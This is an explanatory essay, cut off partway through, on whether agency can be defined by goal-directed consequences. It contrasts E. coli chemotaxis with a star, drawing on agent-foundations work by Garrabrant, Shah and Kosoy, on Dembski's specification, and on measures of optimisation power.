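# Defining agency by goal-directed consequences: telling a bacterium from a star

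## The question and the two examples

An agent, loosely speaking, is something that acts so as to bring something about. People are the standard case. Many biologists extend the word to other animals, and some extend it even to single cells such as the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards food. Hardly anyone extends it to a star, although a star affects its surroundings far more than a bacterium does. One proposal for telling them apart by consequences is that a system behaves like an agent if what it does makes some outcome more likely than it would be by chance, and if someone could have stated that outcome without first studying what the system does. We can call this the teleological test, after teleology, the explanation of a thing by the end it serves, as in saying that the heart beats in order to move the blood.

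The laws of physics do not explain why the bacterium would count as an agent and the star would not, because every particle in both follows the same laws. A short contribution to Edge, an online magazine of ideas, states the puzzle this way: we readily ascribe action to a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient, yet "physics has no 'doings' only happenings", and the bacterium is just a physical system.

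Thermodynamics does not help much either. A living cell is an organised state far from equilibrium, with matter and energy flowing through it. *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) points out that the same description fits a hurricane. A star, which gives off energy for as long as it shines, is also far from equilibrium. The essay's answer is that hurricanes "just are", while living things have goals, such as finding food and surviving. That may well be right, but it mostly restates the puzzle. We still have to say what it takes for a bacterium to have a goal, without assuming that it is alive or has a mind.

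### Which sense of "agent"

Philosophers use the word "agency" in many senses, some of which require far more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens with a very broad one, in which things act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations. Agency in this sense is almost everywhere, and a star that warms a planet is an agent.

The usual sense is far narrower and ties agency to intentional action. Its modern form goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), who held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, where a reason typically joins a goal to some view of how to reach it. Suppose a woman switches on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "switching on the light". The standard theory of action adds that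 mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. A bacterium almost certainly does not meet this condition. Davidson thought that having the required attitudes took language, and so that only humans had them.

So the broad sense of agency includes both the star and the bacterium, but the narrow sense includes neither. Counting only the bacterium as an agent requires a sense in between. The encyclopedia describes one candidate, the "minimal agency" that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. It requires goal-directed behaviour but no mental representation of the goal, and they ascribed it to organisms as simple as bacteria.

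James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, objects to applying the word "agency" to all of life. He told Quanta Magazine that the word takes its meaning from human talk of intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that using it so broadly risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to cells. He objects more to the word than to the phenomenon, since he accepts that organisms are goal-directed and thinks natural selection made them so. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. The teleological test needs only the second claim because it concerns agent-like behaviour, so a reader who thinks that no bacterium is really an agent can still ask why a bacterium behaves like one and a star does not.

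### The star

A star is a ball of plasma, which consists of atomic nuclei and the electrons separated from them. Astronomers commonly call it gas, which astro4edu's glossary entry *Star* describes as a slight abuse of terms. A star begins as a cloud of dust and gas. Gravity pulls the cloud's layers towards the centre, and the contraction makes the interior hotter and denser. Without nuclear reactions, the collapse would continue. But when the interior gets hot enough, hydrogen nuclei begin to fuse into helium, which releases energy and raises the pressure inside.

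The teaching notes of CHARA, an astronomy centre at Georgia State University, describe where this leads. The star reaches hydrostatic equilibrium, a state in which the outward force from the change in pressure exactly balances the inward pull of gravity. In symbols,

$$\frac{dP}{dr} = -\frac{G\,m(r)\,\rho(r)}{r^2}$$

where $P$ is the pressure at distance $r$ from the centre, $\rho(r)$ the density there, $m(r)$ the mass inside that distance and $G$ the gravitational constant. The minus sign means that pressure falls from the centre outwards, so each layer gets a stronger push from below than from above, and the difference holds the layer up. A star spends most of its life in this condition. The supply of hydrogen sets the limit, as ESA/Hubble's *Star* explains, because the energy from fusion is what prevents the collapse.

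Astronomers can explain all of this with forces and reactions, without mentioning a goal. A *perturbation* is a disturbance that pushes a system off its course, such as a slight squeeze of the star's layers. Stars recover from small perturbations, which will complicate defining agency by goal-directed consequences.

### The bacterium

*Run-and-tumble dynamics of Escherichia coli is governed by its mechanical properties* (Wu-Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical body of *E. coli* as a rod about 2.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and 0.9 wide. Two to seven helical filaments, called flagella, trail from it, each about 8 micrometres long with a reversible rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a single bundle that works as a propeller, and the cell swims roughly straight, which biologists call a run. When one or more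 motors reverse, their flagella leave the bundle and the cell turns to a new heading. This is a tumble, and according to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* it doesn't move the cell any significant distance.

Biologists usually quote about 1 second for a run and 0.1 seconds for a tumble. Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015) measured both again by following cells in three dimensions, in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*. From 2,551 swimming cells and nearly four hours of combined tracks, they got 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 seconds for tumbles, with an average turn of 57 degrees.

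Swimming speed is less settled. Taute and colleagues found an average of 40 micrometres per second, the classic 1972 tracking study found 14, and Wu-Zhang and colleagues cite 29, give or take 6. Taute and colleagues attribute the difference between their figure and the 1972 one to differences in the fluids in which the cells grew or swam. They also note that the 1972 apparatus followed hand-picked cells one at a time and could not track the fastest ones. At 29 micrometres per second, a cell covers about a dozen body lengths every second.

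Without a chemical gradient, the chance of a tumble in the next instant hardly depends on when the last one occurred, so run durations follow an exponential distribution. The probability that a run lasts longer than $t$ seconds is $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the mean duration. With a mean of 1 second, about one run in twenty lasts longer than three seconds. Even without tumbling, the cell could not hold a course for long, because collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

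A chemical gradient changes when a bacterium tumbles. Movement up or down such a gradient is called *chemotaxis*, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how it works. When molecules of an attractant bind to receptors on the cell, the receptors change shape and inhibit CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached triggers tumbling, so more attractant leads to fewer tumbles and longer runs. A second, slower set of reactions adds methyl groups to the receptors or removes them. This gives the cell a short memory, so it responds to the current concentration compared with the concentration a few seconds ago.

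The cell cannot choose a heading, and each tumble sends it off in a largely random direction. But runs that happen to lead towards more attractant last longer than runs that lead away, so over many runs the cell drifts towards higher concentrations. Physicists call such a path a biased random walk. According to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*, the cell's machinery can discriminate concentrations over about five orders of magnitude, starting from around three attractant molecules in a volume the size of the cell.

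*Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* reports how single cells moved in a small chamber, with and without a gradient of an attractant called MeAsp. Without the gradient, neither ordinary *E. coli* nor a mutant strain lacking CheR, the enzyme that adds the methyl groups, showed any drift. With the gradient, the mutants still showed no bias, but a line that had evolved from them in the laboratory and regained some chemotaxis clearly drifted. The mutant and its descendant are both alive and swim by the same physics, but the mutant lacks a connection between where the attractant lies and how the cell moves.

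That connection depends on *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. If the attractant had been on the other side of the chamber, the evolved cells would have drifted the other way, and the mutants would have wandered exactly as before.

### The definition and the question about the star

The test comes from a discussion in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to say precisely what an agent is. In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked on a forum for such work whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. That is, must anything that behaves like an agent have, somewhere in it or in its history, the inner workings of one? Garrabrant admitted that he did not know what either phrase should mean, and he invited definitions under which the implication would be both true and useful. According to Dovetail's *Agent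 structure problem*, the question became popular when John Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

One respondent defined the first phrase by saying that behaviour is agent-like if it consists of actions that raise the odds of some "a-priori-specifiable consequence" above chance. The respondent immediately added that bacteria qualify, then claimed that such behaviour mainly requires information about the world and about the effects of one's actions.

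A reader then asked whether the definition also covered the behaviour of a star. The respondent said no, mainly because of the words "a-priori-specifiable". To say that "stars shine" would be "painting a target around the arrow", like an archer who shoots at a blank wall and then draws the bullseye where the arrow landed. Someone would be working out what the star will do and then calling that its aim. The respondent thought the bacterium was different, because an observer could expect it to act in ways that maximise its inclusive genetic fitness, roughly its success in passing on copies of its genes, directly or through relatives. That expectation would "certainly qualify" as specifiable in advance, presumably because it follows from the theory of natural selection and doesn't require observing this particular cell. The respondent did not explain why they chose fitness rather than food as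 the outcome.

The respondent also supposed that "more likely than chance" entails a range of possible actions, with different actions occurring in different possible universes but leading to the same consequence. This adds substantially to the original wording, which does not plainly require the actions to vary.

Together, the definition and the reply contain four conditions. There must be an *outcome*, a state of the world or a set of such states, which may be as narrow as "the cell is at the top of the gradient" or as wide as "the cell's genes are still around in a thousand generations". There must be an *advance specification*, a statement of the outcome that does not draw on observation of the behaviour it is meant to explain. There must be a *baseline*, a probability distribution that gives the chance of the outcome without the steering, because "more likely" requires a comparison.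 Finally, the system must reach the same outcome by doing different things in different circumstances.

A little notation makes the last two conditions easier to handle. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system has received from its surroundings to what it does next. The policy of *E. coli*, much simplified, is to tumble rarely if attractant has risen over the past few seconds and more often if it has not. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $O$ for the outcome and $P_0$ for the baseline. The comparison with chance is then

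$$P(O \mid \pi) > P_0(O).$$

The demand for varied action requires circumstances $c$ and $c'$ for which $\pi(c)$ and $\pi(c')$ differ, while $O$ tends to follow in both. An outcome can be reliable even when the action doesn't vary. A commenter on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem*, a later discussion of Garrabrant's question, gave the example of nuclear weapons, which overwhelm almost anything around them and so make one outcome very likely, but do the same thing whatever their environment. The commenter suggested requiring actions to be specific to the starting situation, which would rule out nuclear weapons.

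Many writers on agents describe goals with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. The teleological test requires only a single outcome, which is equivalent to a utility function that equals 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. For the bacterium, the utility function could instead be the concentration of attractant around the cell.

The respondent concedes that every step towards being specific "is also a step towards making my 'theorem' completely trivial". The theorem was that agent-like behaviour requires a process that uses information about the world. Suppose "agent-like behaviour" is defined as varying one's actions with the circumstances so that the same outcome follows. The theorem then reduces to "X = X", because actions that vary in this way carry information about the circumstances, and so the definition already includes the conclusion.

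This damages the theorem much more than the definition, since we can ask whether a star or a bacterium meets the four conditions without using the theorem. A more awkward problem is that the respondent had counted the bacterium as an agent before anyone mentioned stars, and then wrote of *trying* to rule stars out. Conditions adjusted to give two verdicts already decided are open to the same complaint about targets and arrows. Each condition therefore has to be justified separately and tested against both systems, starting with the one the respondent relied on most.

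## Stating the outcome before looking at the behaviour

The outcome must be stated in advance so that an observer can't watch what a system does and then call the result its goal. But "in advance" could mean more than one thing, and which meaning we choose matters a good deal.

### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed how empty the idea of a goal becomes without a limit on goals. Take any policy $\pi$. Write $h$ for everything that has happened so far and $a$ for an action, and define

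$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy scores 1 at every step. Any policy that departs from it scores less, so $\pi$ maximises $U$. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, a system that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and a policy made by choosing an action at random for each possible history. None of them pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, yet each maximises a utility function. A star also maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history of every particle in its plasma and 0 to all other histories.

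Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if a system's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the system chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people took this to imply that a very capable AI system must pursue goals, but Shah's construction shows that this does not follow. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it.

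We could let utility functions rank only snapshots of the world, not whole histories. Shah accepts that the theorem can be more interesting in that case. But snapshots can't express every goal we care about, such as keeping a promise. They also don't exclude the star, because someone can still pick the exact arrangement of its plasma at noon tomorrow and call that the goal.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. Fernandez asks whether "it maximises this utility function" is the best explanation of the behaviour, and gives little weight to its being merely a possible one. That seems right, and it points to two separate faults in the contrived $U$. Nobody could write it down without already knowing the policy, and it is as long as the policy. Each fault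 suggests a different reading of "in advance".

### Patterns that do not come from the event

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, worked on almost the same problem and used the same image of an archer. He is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things come from an intelligent cause, and he wanted a rule for deciding when chance cannot explain an event. Biologists reject his conclusion about living things because natural selection explains complex adaptations without a designer. In *Another Way to Detect Design?* (Metanexus), Dembski reports their response that natural selection generates exactly the kind of pattern he describes. The distinction he started from is still useful here because it doesn't depend on his conclusion about living things.

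Dembski distinguishes patterns we have independently of an event from patterns we read off the event. He begins with the significance tests of the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which a researcher chooses a set of results before the experiment and rejects the chance hypothesis if an improbable result falls inside that set. Choosing the set beforehand stops the researcher from fitting it to the result.

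But Dembski thinks it is too strict to require that the outcome be stated before looking at the behaviour. A codebreaker finds the key to a cipher only after recording the enemy's message, yet once the key produces readable sentences, nobody doubts that the message had a meaning. Similarly, a biologist who first thinks of "reaches the food" after an hour at the microscope can still use that outcome, as long as it has some support besides what the biologist saw in that hour.

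It is harder to say exactly what independence is. Dembski proposed several conditions, and two of them matter most here. Let $E$ be the event, $H$ the hypothesis that it happened by chance, and $I$ the background knowledge. The knowledge must be irrelevant to the event if chance produced it, so that

$$P(E \mid H, I) = P(E \mid H).$$

Someone must also be able to use $I$ alone to produce a description that covers $E$. Dembski says that if knowledge that should be irrelevant still yields a description that fits, this gives reason to doubt the chance hypothesis.

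Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, argued that these conditions don't help to detect design. Their main example, taken from Dembski, is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who decided which party came first on the ballot. He claimed to have drawn lots, but he put his own party, the Democrats, first in 40 of 41 elections. Anyone can produce a description that covers this record, because anyone can in principle list every possible sequence of 41 Ds and Rs. Even a tautology meets the requirement. Whether a person can produce a given description also depends on the language and the computing procedure, and neither bears on whether Caputo cheated. According to Fitelson and colleagues, the evidence against him is that cheating makes his record far more probable than fair draws do.

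Dembski objected that this comparison leaves out a step. Under fair draws, the exact sequence had a probability of about 1 in 2 trillion, as did every other sequence. The suspicious event is "at least 40 Democrats out of 41", which covers 42 sequences and has a probability of about 1 in 50 billion. The second part of the Metanexus essay also asks which event we should compute probabilities for when we notice a pattern only afterwards. Dembski thinks his critics cannot explain where the grouping comes from.

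They may not need one. Suppose a dishonest official would put his own party first nine times in ten. The exact sequence in Caputo's record is then about three billion times as probable as it would be under fair draws, without any grouping of sequences. Dembski's difficulty returns, though, if someone proposes that Caputo wanted precisely this sequence, with a Republican in precisely that year. This hypothesis gives the record a probability of 1, so it fits better than any rival. It is Shah's utility function applied to ballots. We dismiss it because nothing we know about officials or elections supports it, whereas we have good reason to think a Democrat might favour Democrats.

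An outcome is therefore specified independently of the behaviour only if we can pick it out from the alternatives using knowledge that doesn't include the behaviour. Being able to write the outcome down beforehand isn't enough, because someone could write down every possible outcome.

### Short goals and long records

The other fault of the contrived utility function is its length. We can measure this by its *description length*, the number of bits in its shortest description in a fixed language. Dembski later moved in this direction in *Specification* (2005), which has a section on compressibility. There he measures how special a pattern is partly by counting the patterns with descriptions at least as simple.

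Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices between two options, and suppose that without any theory we would treat each choice as the toss of a fair coin. Writing the record down then takes 1,000 bits. If a goal correctly predicts a fraction $q$ of the choices, an efficient code can store the record as the goal plus a list of corrections, and the corrections take about $H(q)$ bits per choice, where

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

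So the goal saves about $1000\,(1 - H(q))$ bits on the record, from which we subtract the bits needed to state the goal.

| Goal | Choices predicted | Bits saved on the record | Bits to state the goal | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the record | 100% | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Short goal | 60% | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Short goal | 80% | 278 | 20 | 258 |

The copied goal predicts all of the behaviour without explaining any of it. At 60% accuracy, the short goal saves barely more bits than it takes to state, especially since stating the accuracy figure takes roughly another five bits. At 80%, it has clearly captured something about the system.

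The same arithmetic shows why a short goal can count as specified in advance even when someone finds it afterwards. Suppose an observer tries all of the roughly one million 20-bit goals on a record of coin tosses. The best goal will match about 57 or 58% of the tosses by chance. A 20-bit goal has to match about 58% before it saves more bits than it takes to state, so counting those 20 bits almost exactly offsets the advantage of searching through a million candidates. But a search through every possible 1,000-bit goal will always find one that matches perfectly. This is why the codebreaker can look for the key after hearing the message, provided that the key is much shorter than the message.

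As an illustration, suppose a swimming bacterium tumbles in 7% of tenth-of-a-second intervals while attractant is rising and in 13% while it is falling, with equal time spent on each. An observer who knew nothing of the gradient would expect tumbles in 10% of the intervals. Although the cell's goal is real, knowing that it tends towards attractant saves less than a hundredth of a bit per interval, or about 7 bits over 1,000 intervals. If the goal takes 20 bits to state, the cell would have to swim for about four and a half minutes before the saving matched that.

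### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, gave brevity a more demanding form. Her definition compares the goal with the simplest way of doing equally well at it, where the 1,000-choice example compared the goal with one record of behaviour. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence at least $g$ (for some $g > 0$) if there is a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that, for every policy $\pi'$,

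$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U] \;\Longrightarrow\; C(\pi') \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + C(U) + g.$$

The left-hand side picks out the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]$ is the average utility that $\pi$ achieves in the environments that are likely under $\zeta$. The right-hand side requires every such policy to be more complex than the beliefs and the goal combined, by at least $g$.

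The prior $\zeta$ represents what a system with this policy would have to believe about its surroundings for the policy to make sense. The fixed reference prior $\zeta_0$ gives more weight to simpler environments, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \| \zeta)$ measures in bits how far $\zeta$ differs from it. Without this term, someone could encode the behaviour in the prior by choosing one under which any departure from $\pi$ leads to disaster. Such a prior is far from $\zeta_0$, so the divergence cancels the gain from choosing it.

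$C$ measures an object's complexity. It is the length of the program that produces the object, plus weighted terms for the time and memory used in preparing and running the object. The time terms are logarithmic. Trying every string of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ steps, whose logarithm is about $n$, so a brute-force search adds roughly as much to $C$ as writing the $n$ bits into the program.

Kosoy included computation because "the best policy for $U$ given $\zeta$" is itself a description of a policy, and it is hardly longer than $U$ and $\zeta$ together. If we counted only description length, an excellent chess player would seem no more complex than the rule for recognising checkmate. Counting computation restores the difference, because checking for checkmate is quick, while winning takes either a long search or a lot of stored knowledge. Kosoy later found that a version that doesn't count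 computation also works. It uses Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces an object) and an ideal prior that no program can compute.

To see what happens to the contrived utility function, note that $\pi$ does as well as itself. It must therefore satisfy its own condition, which gives

$$g \le C(\pi) - C(U) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta).$$

Shah's $U$ contains the whole policy, so $C(U)$ is about equal to $C(\pi)$, and $g$ can't be much above 0. The same inequality applies to the system that always picks the action starting with "A". Its goal is short, but its policy is too, so $g$ can't be large.

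Someone objected to Kosoy that a small wrapper can turn any policy into the maximiser of some reward, so describing a policy in terms of a goal only ever adds a small overhead. She replied that even a small overhead is far too much, because if a policy really pursues a goal, the description of the goal should be much shorter than the description of the policy.

### When a short description fits the opposite goal

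Even so, we may not be able to use brevity to work out *which* goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer who knew a person's entire policy $\pi$ could work out what that person wanted. People make mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. The pair must satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

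Any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ regardless. The obvious remedy is to prefer simpler pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails in any reasonable programming language, and that the following pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
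- a planner that greedily takes the best-rewarded action, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that greedily takes the *worst*-rewarded action, with the same rewards made negative.

The greedy pair is the same as Shah's construction. None of the three pairs above can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour, because every pair that fits produces $\pi$ when we apply its planner to its reward, and a few extra instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann then argue, less formally, that the pair we would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to contain details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

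Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no length to the description. "It likes attractant and is fairly good at finding it" is about as short as "it hates attractant and is equally bad at avoiding it", and both descriptions fit the same swimming. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone.

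The teleological test avoids part of this problem because it concerns what a system makes more likely. It doesn't matter whether a cell reached the top of the gradient by aiming for it competently or by aiming for the bottom and always choosing the worst move. The other pairs are still a problem, because they bring back the contrived goals that specifying the outcome in advance was supposed to remove.

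Kosoy's measure removes them, because it has no separate planner in which to hide a policy, and a goal that merely copies the policy leaves no surplus. It also rules out the reversed goal. If the cell hated attractant, almost any simple policy would do at least as well as climbing towards it, so a high score would be impossible. But these results depend on assuming that a system with a goal pursues it well, which is plausibly a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

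Kosoy presented one of her conjectures as opposing Armstrong's thesis. Under this conjecture, if a policy scores high enough on two different pairs of prior and utility function, the best policy for one pair will do almost as well as possible on the other, so both pairs amount to nearly the same goal. When a critic objected that this would still not reveal the unknown utility function, she replied that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves that function, whether or not we can write it down. She also thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work, so her reply to Armstrong is still a research programme. It also applies only to policies with a high $g$, and we have no reason yet to think that a bacterium has one.

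### Round and shining

If "in advance" means only "without having observed this star", the star passes the test more easily than the respondent's answer suggests. An astrophysicist who knows the mass and composition of a gas cloud can work out that it will contract into a round body, heat up and shine. But the respondent objected to "reasoning about what the system would actually do", which rules out predictions from the system's own mechanism as well as observation.

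The stronger ban, on identifying an outcome from the mechanism that produces it, excludes "stars shine", because only the physics of hot plasma singles out shining as the outcome. (A physicist could also state rising entropy as an outcome for a star, but the problem there is what we count as chance.) The ban equally excludes the prediction that a bacterium will climb the gradient, if that prediction comes from knowing how receptors, CheA and CheY work. The bacterium passes only if some *other* body of knowledge points to the same outcome. So independence can separate the two systems, but only if it includes this stronger ban.

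Requiring only that a goal have a short description does not distinguish a bacterium from a star. A star "becomes round" and "shines", and these descriptions are as short as "reaches the food", and probably shorter, because food is complicated to define. Adding that the goal must concern something outside the system doesn't help either, because a star also "warms its planets", which is just as easy to describe briefly.

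A better question is whether the star's policy is more complex than its supposed goal. The policy is almost constant, because very little that reaches a star from outside changes how it shines. If the policy is that simple, Kosoy's inequality leaves $g$ close to 0. Choosing roundness as the goal doesn't help, because doing well at it doesn't require an elaborate policy, and a falling raindrop is nearly round without one.

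A star is enormously complex, with something like $10^{57}$ particles in turbulent motion, but knowing that it shines lets us predict almost nothing about which way any of them is going. Nearly all of the complexity therefore remains after we have stated the goal. How much stating the goal reduces it depends on what we would have expected from the plasma otherwise. In the 1,000-choice example that expectation was a fair coin, and a star has no obvious equivalent.

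This measure barely separates the bacterium from the star. "Tumble less when attractant has been rising" is a complete policy for climbing a gradient, and it is about as short as the goal. A bacterium that follows a gradient therefore scores much closer to the star than to a chess player.

The choice of language makes a close comparison even less reliable. The lengths two languages give can differ by a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. It hardly matters for a policy that takes a billion bits to describe, but for one that takes a few dozen, the choice of language can decide the result. Fitelson and colleagues made the same complaint about Dembski's conditions.

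### Fitness as the stated outcome

The respondent's own example was that bacteria act to maximise their inclusive fitness. This outcome does have support that is independent of the mechanism. Darwin began from what breeders had achieved with animals and plants, as the Metanexus essay recalls, and his theory does not depend on observations of how cells swim.

Fitness also suits the brevity condition better than food does, which may be a reason to prefer it. Besides finding food, a cell repairs its DNA, switches between sugars and controls when it divides, and its genome of about 4.6 million base pairs could hold some 9 million bits of instructions. The outcome "leaves many copies of its genes" is short compared with a description of all that behaviour. If no much simpler policy would do as well in the places where *E. coli* lives, then $g$ could be large for the cell as a whole even though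 it is tiny for the swimming. Testing this would be very hard, because it would mean ruling out every simpler policy and including the penalty, through the prior, for whatever the cell's policy assumes about its surroundings.

But we can predict very little from fitness until we know what raises it. To predict from fitness that *E. coli* will swim towards aspartate, a biologist has to know that it can live on aspartate. Growing the cells in a flask can show this without anyone watching them swim, so the prediction is still independent of the swimming. That independence is lost if the biologist explains each behaviour only after seeing it, saying that a cell that swims is finding food, one that keeps still is saving energy, and one that swims away is avoiding competitors. The goal has then been chosen to fit the behaviour again. To avoid this, the biologist has to say first which behaviour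 would raise fitness in these surroundings, and accept that the cell may do something else.

In the evolution experiment, cells climbed a gradient of MeAsp, a chemical they can't use as food but which resembles aspartate closely enough to bind to the same receptor. Climbing gained them nothing, so "more attractant" described their behaviour correctly but "more fitness" did not. The mutants without CheR came from the same long history of selection and didn't climb at all. Selection explains why traits that worked in past surroundings are common today, but it doesn't guarantee that each cell now does whatever would leave the most descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about people when they reject, as certainly false, the assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

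"Maximises" is therefore too strong. It is also unclear, because a maximum depends on the alternatives being compared, and nobody has said what else a cell of that size could do. But the teleological test requires only that the outcome be more likely. In a gradient of real food, cells that can climb will probably eat more and divide more often than mutants that wander, and a biologist could predict this without having seen either swim. Whether this makes the outcome more likely than *chance* depends on whether a wandering mutant is the right comparison.

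## More likely than chance, compared with what

A mutant that wanders blindly is a natural standard of chance for a bacterium, though not the only one, and there is no equivalent mutant for a star. Depending on the standard we choose, the teleological test can give a star a far higher score than any bacterium or a score close to zero.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure the gap in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the goal, then works out what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the system reached. The *optimisation power* is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

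Suppose there are eight outcomes and a system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits, one for each halving from 1 to 1/4. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0.

Counting treats all eight outcomes as equally likely. If they aren't, we can use the baseline $P_0$ instead:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

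The teleological test has only two ranks, because the outcome $O$ either occurs or doesn't. Reaching $O$ scores $-\log_2 P_0(O)$ and missing it scores 0. If we take the average score under a policy $\pi$ and subtract the average score under the baseline, we get

$$\big[P(O \mid \pi) - P_0(O)\big]\,\big(-\log_2 P_0(O)\big).$$

This is positive exactly when $P(O \mid \pi) > P_0(O)$, so it passes the same systems as the test and also measures by how much they pass.

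The subtraction matters because picking one of the eight outcomes at random still scores about 1.1 bits on average, so a positive score doesn't show that anything steered the outcome. A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a related objection. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though a random process would score that high only once in 1,024 tries. Fitelson and colleagues made the same point about Caputo's ballots.

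### Measures that use utilities

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, which can give odd results. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely under the baseline, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome. Another produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but the second has the higher expected score, about 0.8 bits against 0.6.

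In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that takes account of how much better one outcome is than another. One version replaces the share of probability with a share of expected utility, measuring every utility from the worst outcome. They rejected it because the score can change when we add an outcome that will never happen. Take eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The second best scores about 1.1 bits. If we add a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, the score rises to 2.0 bits. (They say that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low. Their formula instead pushes it towards Yudkowsky's original figure, but the complaint is still a good one.)

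They also examined a result by John Wentworth, which converts a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising a description length. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility, so the size of a bit depends on the scale we choose for utility. If the bacterium's utility is the concentration of attractant around it, switching from micromolar to nanomolar units multiplies its score by a thousand without changing how it swims.

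The follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*, listed six formal properties that a good measure should have:

- it varies continuously with its inputs;
- it doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by a positive number;
- it doesn't change if we add a constant to them;
- it is zero when expected utility stays the same;
- it is higher when expected utility is higher;
- its value for a random mixture of two actions is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is.

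The only kind of measure with all six properties is expected utility itself, shifted so that the baseline scores 0 and then rescaled, which tells us little that we didn't already know. Scott Garrabrant, whose question about agent-like behaviour started the discussion, suggested giving up the last property. His measure finds the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would do at least as well as the system did. An action that greatly disturbs the world gets no extra credit if a slight disturbance would have achieved as much.

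If the outcome is a single yes or no, we don't need utilities and can set most of these difficulties aside. But all of these measures still need someone to supply a baseline first. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends on what we think would happen by default in each place. The commenter called working out that default distribution "the entire problem, basically".

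### Three baselines for the star

The simplest baseline treats every arrangement of the particles as equally likely. Suppose a star forms from a cloud a million times as wide as itself, so that the star fills $10^{-18}$ of the cloud's volume. If we scattered the particles at random through the cloud, each would have a $10^{-18}$ chance of landing where the star is now, which corresponds to about 60 bits. A star has something like $10^{57}$ particles, so "all the matter is in one small ball" scores about $6 \times 10^{58}$ bits, even if we ignore how fast the particles move.

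Any bacterium scores far lower than the star on this baseline. A cell of *E. coli* has very roughly a hundred billion atoms, so even if we scored the assembly of its whole body in the same way, the star's score would be higher by a factor of about $10^{46}$. A pebble would also score higher than the bacterium. The score grows with the number of particles, so it mostly measures size.

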